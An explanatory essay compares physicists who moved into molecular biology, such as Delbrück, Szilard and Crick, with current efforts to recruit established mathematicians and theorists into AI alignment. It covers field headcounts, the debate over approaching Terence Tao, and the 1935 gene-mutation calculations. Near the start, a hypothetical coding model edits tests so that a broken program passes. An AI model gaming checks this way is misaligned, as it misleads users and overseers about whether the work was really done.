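# Drawing Established Scientists into a Young Field: Physicists in Biology, Mathematicians and Computer Scientists in AI Alignment

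## Why compare physicists in biology with mathematicians in AI alignment?

Molecular biology, the study of heredity and other life processes through the structure and behaviour of large molecules, took shape between the 1930s and the 1950s. Several of its founders had trained as physicists, including Max Delbrück, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins. AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, is a young field now, somewhat as molecular biology was then. Some people in the field want to recruit mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who are already established elsewhere. The physicists made a similar move, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out.

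### Alignment, capabilities and theory

Suppose a company trains an AI model to write computer programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever their aims, and here that means getting the model to solve harder programming problems. Alignment research tries to get the model to solve the problem the user set rather than edit the tests so that a broken program passes. The two overlap in practice. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback has people compare a model's answers, then trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, call this today's primary alignment technique, but it also helped turn text predictors into assistants that companies could sell.

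"AI safety" includes alignment, but also testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and limiting the damage a badly aligned model could do.

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can compute, learn, prove or keep secret, and what resources they need to do so. Theoretical computer scientists may write very little software. They typically start from an exact definition, such as what makes a code "secure", and prove that every method of a certain kind succeeds or that none can. Complexity theorists study how quickly the time needed for a task grows with the size of the input. Learning theorists study how many examples a learner needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. Mathematicians work the same way on a wider range of objects, such as numbers, shapes and random processes, often with no application in mind.

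Mathematicians appeal to alignment researchers because a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, while testing shows only how an AI system behaves in the situations somebody thought to try. Researchers cannot safely stage beforehand the situations that worry them most, such as a system more able than its overseers acting at large scale over long periods. Resolution's founders therefore want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in controlled settings will carry over to uncontrolled ones. They hope for guarantees that hold under simplifying assumptions about how training works, and do not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI.

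### Molecular biology in dates

Phage, short for bacteriophage, is a virus that infects bacteria; DNA is the molecule that carries hereditary information.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1932 | The physicist Niels Bohr gives the lecture "Light and Life" in Copenhagen, with Delbrück in the audience. |
| 1935 | Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Karl Zimmer and Delbrück publish a physical account of gene mutation. |
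| 1937 | Delbrück leaves Berlin for the California Institute of Technology. |
| 1938 | Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation uses the name "molecular biology". |
| 1943 | Salvador Luria and Delbrück show that bacteria become resistant to phage through random mutation. |
| 1944 | Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty report that DNA can pass a hereditary trait between bacteria. |
| 1944 | The physicist Erwin Schrödinger publishes *What Is Life?* |
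| 1945 | Delbrück starts a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. |
| 1947 | Britain's Medical Research Council sets up a Cambridge unit for Max Perutz and John Kendrew. |
| 1952 | Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase find that phage injects mainly DNA, and little protein, into bacteria. |
| 1953 | James Watson and Crick publish the double-helix structure of DNA. |
| 1958 | Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl show that each new DNA molecule keeps one old strand. |
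| 1961 | Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei decipher the first "word" of the genetic code. |
| 1962 | Watson, Crick, Wilkins, Perutz and Kendrew receive Nobel Prizes. |

### What makes a field young

A newcomer to number theory finds famous open problems, a shared standard of proof, journals whose editors know who can review a paper, and university posts dedicated to the subject. A young field has few of these. Molecular biology had no commonly used name when Delbrück began studying phage, and the *Journal of Molecular Biology* first appeared in 1959, six years after the discovery of the double helix.

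Alignment shows most of the same signs. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, writes in *The Field of AI Alignment* that he had hoped the field would move from "pre-paradigmatic" to "paradigmatic". The terms come from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the problems and methods a scientific community shares. Wentworth thinks some of this has happened, but around tractable problems that he considers the wrong ones.

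Alignment researchers also publish in unusual ways. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some publish their findings mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong, a web forum where many of them gather. Existing members of its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, decide whom to admit, and a professional job in alignment is not enough to qualify. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. These included not knowing how to write machine learning papers and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Speed is another reason, since even the fastest conferences take about three months. As a result, fewer outsiders check the work, and an established academic who looks in may see a hobby group. Krueger told Transformer that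 until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe".

More students now want to work on AI safety. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in the field with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, but the field lacks people to supervise them. Resolution's founders say the shortage of experienced researchers is one reason funders can't spend their money, and admit that they may worsen it by trying to recruit the same people. This shortage explains the interest in people who are already senior in other fields.

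### How many people work on it

The fullest recent count of people working on technical AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese listed 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents in each. The total was about 600, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. At the fitted growth rate of 21% a year, it would be a little over 700 by late 2026.

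This count is probably too low. Readers pointed out that each of McAleese's revisions had raised the numbers for earlier years, and one calculated from the pattern that the current total might fall short by 50 to 100%. The count is weakest for the large companies, where McAleese gives OpenAI 15 people, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, makes a separate rough estimate of safety staff at the leading companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the estimate at about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at four companies, including some 200 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figures of 15 and 200 cannot both be right under the same definition of safety staff. The larger one presumably includes people who work on misuse, product safeguards and similar problems, whom McAleese left out.

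Alignment proper is smaller, though how much smaller depends on what counts as alignment. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. They named only the Alignment Research Center (a small theory group), probably the organisation that became Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. One commenter replied that they were wrong to exclude people who improve the alignment of present models in the hope that the methods will last, and estimated that "a few hundred people" work directly on alignment. That seems the best available figure for alignment in the ordinary sense, within a technical safety field of perhaps 600 to 1,200 people.

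Theorists are a small part of either number. In McAleese's table, the active groups under "agent foundations" (the mathematics of idealised decision-makers) and "theoretical AI safety research" have 12 people in total. Counting two strongly mathematical groups that he lists under interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) would add ten. Even if he missed half the theorists, a few dozen arrivals would double this part of the field. Resolution alone wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, though not all of them would be theorists.

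### The argument about recruiting Terence Tao

For years the usual example of a desirable recruit was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. In June 2022 a LessWrong contributor who signs as P. asked whether anybody had tried to recruit him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment organisations, had written that his institute would "absolutely pay him". But his advisers all told him that money does not persuade people of Tao's rank to work on problems that don't interest them, and the institute's experience with university professors had been similar. P. concluded from this that nobody had even sent Tao an email, drafted one, and gave readers until 23 June to object. P. wrote a second draft to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wanting to know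 why he was waiting. Hassabis had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a team he meant to assemble when human-level AI was near.

Many replies were about manners. The draft told Tao that the problem was urgent and would affect his family, and commenters found this pushy coming from a stranger whose judgement he had no reason to trust. One commenter noted that Tao's blog already attracts cranks who tell him how to spend his time, and that he sensibly ignores them. Several thought that a fellow academic should approach him.

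Other replies discussed whether the plan could work. A commenter with a background in mathematics doubted what Yudkowsky's advisers had said about money, and pointed to a co-author of a celebrated result on sphere packing who had left an associate professorship at MIT for a hedge fund, and to the Fields medallists Huawei had hired. Another said the sender would first have to formulate a problem in one of Tao's own areas, such as random matrix theory, and might do better to look for less famous specialists whose subjects were already related to alignment. A third thought it more promising to approach young people who had done impressive technical work and were "dramatically less busy and famous". During the discussion, news came that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had said publicly that he might consider a year on alignment, would spend a year working on it at OpenAI.

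P. held back the email to Tao after hearing that somebody better placed would contact him. Later readers asked what had come of it, but nobody in the discussion reported a result. Tao gave a major lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, but it was about what AI is doing to mathematics. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that he spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

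P. mentioned the Second World War only as a warning, because P. thought the worst realistic outcome of the email was another Einstein–Szilard letter, the 1939 appeal that alerted the American government to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In a separate LessWrong discussion, *Why are the people who could be doing safety research, but aren’t*, the war served as a model. One participant suggested that the best mathematicians choose topics for their interest, not their importance. Another replied that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, John von Neumann and other scientists had turned to war work because they saw what was at stake. The first then asked whether they had done so before the bomb became a state-backed engineering project. Some had, including Fermi, Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, who helped to bring the government in. But they did politics, engineering and physics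 of a kind they already knew, and did not have to found a new branch of science.

That objection is a good one, and it is why we should look at biology. The wartime physicists mostly stayed inside physics, on a problem whose outline they could already see. Those who went into biology entered a subject with other methods and standards of evidence, where it was unclear what a solution would look like. Wentworth proposes something close to this for alignment. He thinks that physicists who grasp its hardest problems tend to see ways to make progress where others see none, and he would recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the present field. He bases this on his own encounters with such people and cites no historical case. The physicists who entered biology are the obvious case to test his proposal against, and their record is mixed enough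 to be useful. *Ordinary Geniuses*, a book about Delbrück and his friend George Gamow, finds in their careers both the strengths and the weaknesses of a physicist in a new field.

### Where the two cases differ

The physicists who moved into biology had no deadline. The first word of the genetic code was deciphered twenty-nine years after Bohr's lecture, and the result would have been just as valuable after forty. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they plan for theory to affect the training of the largest models in two or three. A mathematician who takes two years to learn the subject would use up most of that time. If superintelligence arrives later than they expect, the comparison with biology is closer.

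Most of the physicists were supported by foundations, universities and research councils, which had no product to sell, whereas much alignment research happens inside companies that do. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The companies also have the models that many researchers want to study, and they have a say in what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on.

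Biology had no real counterpart to AI capabilities research. Weapons laboratories competed for physicists after 1945, but a physicist who studied phage was not helping to build the bomb. In AI, the same person, the same employer and sometimes the same theorem can contribute to both safety and capabilities, since a better account of how neural networks learn is useful for making models both safer and stronger. AI companies also have their own reasons for trying to recruit mathematicians. Scientific American reports that several have made mathematics a top priority because they expect success there to persuade investors that superintelligence is within reach. On receiving a Fields Medal in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI, which also does capabilities research.

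## Which physicists moved into biology, how senior were they, and why did they go?

A few eminent physicists took an interest in biology, but most of those who changed field for good were young, and some had done little in physics by the time they left it. Histories of molecular biology can suggest that eminent physicists founded the field, because they often give physicists the leading part. Some molecular biologists have encouraged this. In 1968 a group of British experts explained that their subject rested largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) points out that they did not mention biology.

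### Ten movers and a sponsor

The table lists ten of the best-known physicists who took up biological questions, plus W. L. Bragg, who mainly helped others. Each age is how old the person was when they first spent serious time on biology. Bernal and Bragg were X-ray crystallographers, who work out how a crystal's atoms are arranged from the way it scatters X-rays.

| Name | Age (year) | Post and standing in physics | What came next | Stayed in biology? |
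|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Delbrück | 26 (1932) | Assistant to Lise Meitner in Berlin; theorist, two years past his doctorate | Theory of the gene, then phage | Yes |
| J. D. Bernal | 33 (1934) | Lecturer at Cambridge; rising crystallographer | X-ray pictures of proteins and viruses | Partly; also worked on liquids and the history of science |
| W. L. Bragg | 48 (1938) | Head of the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge; Nobel Prize at 25 | Backed Perutz and Kendrew's work on proteins | Sponsor |
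| Erwin Schrödinger | 55 (1943) | Head of theoretical physics at a Dublin institute; Nobel Prize in 1933 | Three lectures and a short book | No |
| Maurice Wilkins | 28 (1945) | Lecturer at St Andrews; wartime work on the atomic bomb | X-ray studies of DNA | Yes |
| John Randall | 40 (1945) | Professor at St Andrews; co-inventor of a key component of radar | Built a biophysics group, soon at King's College London | Yes, while a professor of physics |
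| Leo Szilard | 48 (1946) | No permanent post; famous for the nuclear chain reaction | Genetics of bacteria | Yes, for part of his time |
| Francis Crick | 31 (1947) | Designer of naval mines; no doctorate | Structure of proteins and DNA | Yes |
| Seymour Benzer | 26 (1948) | Assistant professor at Purdue; new doctorate on semiconductors | Genetics of phage, later behaviour of flies | Yes |
| George Gamow | 49 (1953) | Professor in Washington; leading nuclear theorist and cosmologist | Proposals for how DNA codes for proteins | No |
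| Walter Gilbert | 28 (1960) | Assistant professor at Harvard; theorist | Messenger RNA, later DNA sequencing | Yes |

Seven of the eleven moved permanently: Delbrück, Wilkins, Randall, Szilard, Crick, Benzer and Gilbert. Their median age when they moved was 28, or 31 if we date Delbrück's move to 1937, when he left Germany on a fellowship in biology. Schrödinger, Gamow and Bragg, who wrote about biology, visited the field or sponsored work in it, had a median age of 49. The sample is only eleven famous people, and it omits physicists who tried biology without success. Still, the age gap is about twenty years, and most of those who stayed were around the postdoc stage, when Wentworth would recruit physicists into alignment.

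Only Randall and Szilard were senior when they moved, meaning they had a permanent post or an established reputation. Neither had to give up a chair in physics, because Randall remained a professor of physics and brought biology into his department, and Szilard had never held a chair in the subject. It was unusual for a senior physicist to start again, but Jean Weigle, the head of the physics institute at the University of Geneva, did so when he came to work under Delbrück in the late 1940s. He was one of two people in the "Class of 49", as Hayes relates in the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993), and he worked on phage until his death in 1968.

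### Delbrück

Delbrück had changed subject once before he met Bohr. He went to university to become an astronomer and tried to write a thesis on novae, stars that suddenly flare up. He gave up because the mathematics was beyond him and the literature was in English, which he couldn't read. By then he had learned a good deal of quantum mechanics, so he wrote a thesis on the bond between two lithium atoms, which he never dared to look at again, according to Hayes (1993) in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

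*Delbruck*, a profile published in the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) magazine Engineering and Science the year he won the Nobel Prize, describes Delbrück as "well launched on a brilliant career in physics" in the early 1930s. It notes that within about four years he worked with or under seven future Nobel laureates. But in 1978 Delbrück told a Caltech interviewer that he had not felt he was doing well in astronomy or physics at the time, and was just hoping that something would come along that he could do well.

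In 1932 Delbrück could become assistant to either Wolfgang Pauli, a leading quantum theorist in Zurich, or the experimental physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin. He chose Berlin, where Meitner's institute was close to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology. His job was to advise Meitner on theory and write theoretical papers. He did some of that, but he also ran a private discussion club of physicists, biologists and biochemists, mostly at his mother's house, and wrote the 1935 paper on gene mutation with two of its members. He later called this "black market research". Meanwhile Meitner and Otto Hahn were bombarding uranium with neutrons and getting more products than they could account for. Delbrück readily explained the products as variants of new heavy elements, when the uranium nuclei were actually splitting. In an interview he called this "immensely stupid of me", though he added that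 everybody else had missed it too.

Max Delbrück, the field's most influential physicist, became a senior scientist only after he had left physics. In 1937 he went to Caltech to learn the genetics of fruit flies, but found the specialists' jargon too much to master in a reasonable time and took up phage instead. From 1940 he taught physics at Vanderbilt University, starting as an instructor, a position Hayes calls "lowly" in the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993). Four institutions offered him senior posts in 1946, and that December he accepted a chair of biology at Caltech. He was 40 and had been working his way into biology for fourteen years.

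### Szilard

Leo Szilard was the most established of those who stayed, and he had considered the move years before he made it. Born in Budapest in 1898, he took his doctorate in Berlin and fled to England in 1933. In London he asked the physiologist A. V. Hill how to go into biology. Hill suggested that he take a job demonstrating physiology to students and learn each lesson the day before he taught it. But in September 1933 Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so he stayed in physics for another thirteen years. He worked with Enrico Fermi on the first reactor, and in July 1945 he circulated a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

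The University of Chicago made Szilard a professor of biophysics in 1946. He talked Aaron Novick, a chemist from the bomb project, into joining him, and the next summer they took Delbrück's phage course. They built the chemostat, a vessel that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate, and used it to measure how often bacteria mutate. Szilard also liked to travel between laboratories and suggest ideas. On a visit to Paris he proposed that a cell might switch on a gene by disabling something that normally blocks it, and Jacques Monod acknowledged the suggestion in his Nobel lecture. Szilard never worked on biology full-time, because he gave much of his energy to arms control. He moved to the Salk Institute, a centre for biological research in California, shortly before he died in 1964.

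### The recruits to phage research

Famous names are a poor guide to who joined the new field. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the training of recruits to phage research in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). According to Hayes, Mullins found that up to 1953 about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences. "Physical sciences" includes chemistry, so physicists were probably fewer than half.

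The absolute numbers were also small. Of the group's three core members, only Delbrück was a physicist. Luria had trained in medicine, and Hershey was a microbiologist. Stent (1966), in *Waiting for the Paradox*, recalled that the group gained only a few recruits in its first five years. It grew faster once Delbrück began his summer course in 1945, which Stent, an early recruit from physical chemistry, described as frankly missionary and aimed at physicists and chemists. Only eight people came to a meeting in Nashville in 1947, and about fifty attended the first international phage symposium in 1952. If Mullins's proportion held for them, some twenty-five had come from physics or chemistry. That was enough to make a difference to a field of this size, but they worked alongside as many biologists, and James Watson, the most famous recruit, had started out studying birds.

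### How far to trust what they said about their motives

Most of what we know about the physicists' motives comes from memoirs, interviews and prize lectures, usually from decades after the move. Few people asked the physicists who failed in biology, or those who considered moving but stayed in physics, so we can't tell whether they had the same motives. Those who succeeded had a reason to tell a good story. Pnina Abir-Am, a historian of molecular biology, argued in 1985 that leading molecular biologists claimed descent from a famous physicist to make their new discipline look respectable.

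Even honest people can misremember their motives. When the Caltech interviewer asked Delbrück why he had chosen Berlin over working with Pauli, he gave the usual reason, that he wanted to be near the biologists, but then admitted, "I remember only what I said about it at some later time". He added that perhaps he had been afraid of not being good enough for Pauli. In the next session he gave the usual reason again, without expressing any doubt.

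Evidence from the time of the move is better, such as a letter, an application, or a sacrifice the person made before anybody could know that it would work out. Only some of the motives below have evidence of this kind.

### Bohr's "Light and Life"

In August 1932 Niels Bohr opened an international congress on light therapy in Copenhagen with a lecture on physics and life. He started from complementarity, his interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some experiments show light behaving as waves and others as particles. No single experiment can show both, yet physicists need both descriptions. Bohr thought biology might be in a similar position. Finding out where all the atoms in an animal are would require interfering with it so much that it died, so a scientist could no longer observe how it behaved when alive. Descriptions in terms of purpose and in terms of atoms might therefore exclude each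 other, even though a full account of life would need both.

Delbrück's interest in biology seems to predate this lecture, which people often credit with turning him into a biologist. Bohr had been talking about biology since at least 1931, when Delbrück spent several months with him. Delbrück found these talks "intriguing and annoying at the same time", because Bohr was vague and did not know enough biology. According to Hayes, Delbrück had already accepted the Berlin job when he went to hear the lecture, and the lecture confirmed his decision. Delbrück had also visited Curt Stern, a fly geneticist at the Berlin institute, before taking the job. Stern recorded all his visitors in a journal and showed Delbrück the entry many years later.

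Bohr's influence on Delbrück passes the test if we mean their conversations over a year or more, not one lecture. Delbrück turned down a post with Pauli and spent his spare time on genetics years before there was any reward for it. Self-doubt may also have helped, since a theorist who isn't sure he can keep up with Pauli gives up less by leaving physics.

Bohr's one important convert was Delbrück, who was very good at recruiting, but Bohr's ideas can't explain why other physicists moved into biology. According to Delbrück, physicists ignored Bohr's lecture because they knew and cared little about biology, and biologists ignored it because they didn't understand quantum mechanics. The biochemist Otto Meyerhof dismissed it out of hand.

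### Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*

Schrödinger's book reached far more people. It grew out of three public lectures he gave in Dublin in February 1943 to an audience of about four hundred. In *What Is Life? Revisited*, Nicholson (2025) reconstructs the book's argument, which starts from the small size of genes. Physical laws are reliable because they average over enormous numbers of atoms, each moving at random. Schrödinger estimated that a gene has no more than about a million atoms, too few for the averaging to work. Yet genes last long enough for the Habsburg family to have passed on its protruding lower lip for centuries.

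Schrödinger proposed that a gene is a molecule whose atoms hold one another in place as firmly as those in a crystal. It can change only by crossing a high energy barrier, which is why mutations are rare. He took this part largely from the 1935 paper by Delbrück and his colleagues. But an ordinary crystal repeats the same pattern, so it could not carry much information. He called the gene an "aperiodic crystal", in which the order of the parts spells out instructions for building the organism, much as dots and dashes spell out words in Morse code. He also expected living matter to involve undiscovered "other laws of physics".

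Stent thought this last idea was what really fascinated the physicists and was probably their most important psychological reason for turning to biology. Several of them credited Schrödinger's book. Benzer said he had always had a latent interest in biology but that the book "turned me on". Wilkins mentioned it in his Nobel lecture. Crick wrote in 1965 that it attracted people who might otherwise never have entered biology.

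According to Nicholson, historians come close to agreeing that Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* had little effect on the rise of molecular biology, and that the field's leaders recognised the book's importance only in retrospect. The public tributes began with Wilkins in 1962, when the field had already won its prizes. Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, called this an "ex post facto bandwagon", in which molecular biologists used a famous text to justify their career choices to others. Evelyn Fox Keller found no suggestion in the book that had proved useful for research. Max Perutz reread it for Schrödinger's centenary and concluded that its true parts were not original and that most of its original parts were already known to be false.

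Perutz's objection is fair about the book's biology, but the book could still recruit people. Robert Olby suggested that Schrödinger deliberately left out the chemical evidence. By explaining the stability of genes through quantum mechanics alone, Schrödinger gave physicists a version of genetics they could follow and get excited about. Biologists were not his main audience, and Stent doubted that the book had much influence on them.

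Molecular biologists recognised the importance of Schrödinger's book before the 1960s, contrary to the claim that they discovered it only then. Edward Yoxen, the historian who studied its reception most closely, counted at least 65 reviews by 1948. In 1946 Gamow organised a conference in Washington on the physics of living matter, with Bohr, Szilard, John von Neumann and Edward Teller among the participants, and Delbrück opened it by telling them that Schrödinger's book had brought them together. In August 1953, less than four months after publishing the double helix and nine years before the Nobel Prize, Crick wrote to Schrödinger that the book had influenced both him and Watson.

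It is much harder to judge how many physicists would have stayed away without the book. William Kingston quotes Schrödinger's biographer, who thought that molecular biology would have developed anyway, but more slowly "and without some of its brightest stars". Perhaps he was right, but the American edition, the first phage course and the end of the war all came in 1945, and each could have increased the number of recruits. Some readers were also half-persuaded already. According to Hayes, Watson's main incentive was the "legendary figure" of Delbrück that he found in the book, but Delbrück had a laboratory and a summer course, and might have attracted recruits without it.

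Many readers also misunderstood Schrödinger's aim. McKaughan (2005), in *The influence of Niels Bohr on Max Delbrück*, regards Bohr's influence as well documented but still subject to misunderstanding. According to Nicholson, Stent and many later writers added to the confusion by conflating Schrödinger's hopes with Bohr's, which were the opposite. Bohr and Delbrück hoped to find a point beyond which physics could not describe life. Schrödinger wanted to show that life works with clockwork precision, and in a private letter he dismissed the application of Bohr's philosophy to other sciences as "Kopenhagen twaddle". By "other laws" he meant new principles compatible with the old ones, just as the laws of electricity would be new to an engineer who knows only steam engines but consistent with the physics he already knows. His book nevertheless helped recruit physicists who came into biology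 looking for the kind of paradox he was trying to avoid. Neither Bohr's hope nor Schrödinger's came true in the form he imagined.

### The bomb and the state of physics

Wilkins's account is the main evidence for the idea that Hiroshima drove physicists into biology. He had worked on the atomic bomb, and said in his Nobel lecture, "Partly on account of the bomb, I had lost some interest in physics". There is no reason to disbelieve him, but the bomb was only part of his explanation. He also said that research on the complex structures controlling life seemed more ambitious than solid-state physics.

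The motive fits the others less well. Szilard's petition is strong contemporary evidence that the bomb troubled him, but he had considered biology twelve years before the bomb existed. Delbrück moved in the 1930s, also before the bomb. Crick had designed mines and Benzer had worked on semiconductors, rather than the bomb. Gamow discussed Schrödinger's book with younger colleagues at Los Alamos while he was helping to develop the hydrogen bomb, so a physicist could be enthusiastic about biology without objecting to weapons work. Most physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb went back to physics.

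Some physicists may have left because physics had become crowded, or because they disliked the large teams that wartime projects had made normal, but there is little evidence that these motives were common. Stent wrote of a "general professional malaise" among physical scientists after the war, but he did not say what caused it. Nicholson collects seven statements by pioneers of molecular biology about Schrödinger's influence, including Stent's, and none of them mentions large teams or crowding in physics. Physicists were also not short of work after 1945, when governments were paying for more research than ever.

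The best evidence of crowding concerns a small group at the top of theoretical physics, well before the war. Delbrück recalled that at Göttingen in the late 1920s there were so many papers on quantum mechanics that most were out of date by the time they appeared. In Zurich he shared an office with Rudolf Peierls, whom he considered "infinitely more competent" than himself. There was plenty of physics left to do, but a good theorist could see that other people were likely to do it first.

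### Emigration

Delbrück, Szilard, Schrödinger and Gamow had all left dictatorships. We know this without relying on memoirs, but it explains where they worked better than what they worked on. Delbrück is the clearest case. To lecture at a German university under the Nazis, he had to attend political camps, and after he had attended two, the authorities still judged him not "mature" enough. This closed off an academic career in Germany and made the offer of a fellowship in America more attractive. But he had turned to biology before Hitler came to power, and Meitner and Hahn had promised to keep his Berlin job open. He was not Jewish, and did not think he deserved any credit for leaving.

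Exile mattered in less direct ways. Delbrück's Berlin club began as a private seminar for theoretical physicists whom he called internal exiles, and they later brought in biologists at his suggestion. Schrödinger gave his lectures because the law required the Dublin institute that had taken him in to hold public lectures every year. In wartime America, Delbrück and Luria were enemy aliens, which left them free to work on phage while most of their colleagues did military research. Emigration gave a few people with an existing interest more time for it, or a reason to present it to the public. It played no part in the moves of Crick, Wilkins, Randall, Benzer or Gilbert.

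### The wish for an open frontier

The attraction of a large unsolved problem is the motive with the best evidence from the time. In 1947 Crick was 31 and had no doctorate, and a German bomb had destroyed the apparatus for his first thesis. In his application to Britain's Medical Research Council for a studentship, he wrote that the field that excited him was the division between the living and the non-living, and gave proteins, viruses and chromosomes as examples. Applicants have reason to sound enthusiastic, but Crick went on to work on the problem he described, and he wrote the application six years before the double helix made that choice look wise.

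Others noticed the same mood. In a 1953 book for general readers, Gamow made fun of the *maladia biologica*, a sickness spreading among physicists who were breeding bacteria when they should have been counting neutrons. Wilkins's later comment that biology seemed more ambitious than solid-state physics reflects this mood as well.

Physicists could find biology attractive without expecting it to reveal new laws of nature. The historian Daniel Kevles describes the pioneers as problem-solvers who may have brought analytical habits and techniques from the physical sciences, but who worked at the laboratory bench to find out how heredity operates. That description fits Crick, Benzer and Gilbert better than Stent's picture of a romantic search for a paradox, which fits Delbrück. By the time Gilbert joined an experiment in Watson's laboratory in 1960, he did not need the promise of a revolution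 in physics, because he could see an interesting problem and people nearby who were already solving it.

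## What could a physicist work on in biology at the start?

In 1960 Gilbert could join an experiment that other people had already designed, but a physicist who turned to biology in the 1930s first had to find an entry problem, meaning one that a newcomer can attack with existing skills. "What is a gene made of?" was not an entry problem, because nobody knew how to start on it with a physicist's tools. The physicists and their partners looked for narrower questions they could answer by measurement. One of their answers was badly wrong, and another took more than twenty years to find.

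### X-raying flies

Geneticists in the early 1930s knew genes mainly by their effects. They could show where a gene sat on a chromosome, but not what it was. Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück (1935), in *Über die Natur der Genmutation und der Genstruktur*, tried to find out by damaging genes with radiation. They preferred radiation to chemicals because physicists understood X-rays well, whereas nobody could tell what form a chemical was in when it reached the gene.

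The geneticist Timoféeff-Ressovsky irradiated male fruit flies and mated them with females from a stock designed by Hermann Muller. If a male's X chromosome had acquired a lethal mutation, a culture bred from it two generations later contained no males, so he could detect an invisible change in one gene at a glance. In 3,058 cultures from untreated flies he found 4 mutations, or 0.13%. The rate rose to 4.2% at 1,500 roentgens (a unit based on how many ions the rays create in air), 8.6% at 3,000 and 15.6% at 6,000. This increase is nearly proportional to the dose, but falls a little short at the highest dose because the method usually counts two lethal mutations on one chromosome as one.

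Karl Zimmer, who worked in the radiation department of a Berlin clinic, asked how many "hits" a gene needs before it mutates. If one hit is enough, a dose D should mutate a fraction 1 − e^(−kD) of the genes, where k is a constant. At low doses, this curve is almost a straight line. The data fitted it better than the two-hit curve, which starts out nearly flat because few genes receive two hits at low doses.

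Zimmer then worked out what a hit was by comparing X-rays with gamma rays, which carry more energy per quantum. At equal doses there are fewer gamma quanta, so if a hit meant absorbing a quantum, gamma rays should have caused fewer mutations. If a hit meant a fast electron passing through, gamma rays should have been about eight times as effective as X-rays. But the two were equally effective, so Zimmer concluded that a hit is a single ionisation or excitation, in which an electron leaves its atom or jumps to a higher energy.

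Delbrück's part explained why one such event could be enough, using an energy-barrier model that Schrödinger later borrowed. Heat makes a gene's atoms vibrate and occasionally gives them enough energy to cross a barrier, U, into another stable arrangement. The rate is W = Z·e^(−U/kT), where Z is the frequency of the vibrations and kT measures the energy of heat at temperature T. Because U is in the exponent, a slightly higher barrier makes an arrangement last much longer. At room temperature, an arrangement lasts on average about a tenth of a second if the barrier is 0.9 electronvolts, sixteen months if it is 1.5, and 30,000 years if it is 1.8.

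An ionisation releases about 30 electronvolts, some twenty times what the jump requires, so the height of the barrier should hardly affect the mutation rate under X-rays. Timoféeff-Ressovsky could check this with two mutations. One arose spontaneously in about 1 in 300,000 cases and the other in about 1 in 12,000. Under X-rays their rates were much closer, at about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,800.

### How big is a gene?

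Delbrück also calculated how much radiation it takes to make a particular mutation, a change in eye colour from normal to "eosin", almost certain. At 6,000 roentgens it appeared in about one reproductive cell in 7,000, so it should become nearly certain at 7,000 times that dose, or 42 million roentgens. One roentgen creates about 2 × 10^12 pairs of ions in a cubic centimetre of living matter, so 42 million create about 10^20. The same volume contains about 10^23 atoms. The mutation therefore becomes likely once the rays have ionised about one atom in a thousand.

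To get from here to a size, suppose that the gene is a small sphere, that every ionisation inside it causes the mutation, and that no ionisation outside it does. One ionisation per thousand atoms then means a target of about a thousand atoms, some 3 nanometres across. History of Information's *Timofeeff-Ressovsky Publishes One of the Key Conceptual Papers in the Early History* mentions calculations of this kind, based on a spherical target. Schrödinger repeated the figure of a thousand atoms in *What Is Life?*

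This is a poor estimate of the size of a gene, partly because the method measures the target for one kind of change, which need not be the whole gene. The problem was already visible in the 1935 data. The mutation from normal to white eyes affects the same gene as the mutation to eosin, but was nearly three times as common under similar doses. Applied to the white-eye mutation, the same arithmetic would make the gene nearly three times as large.

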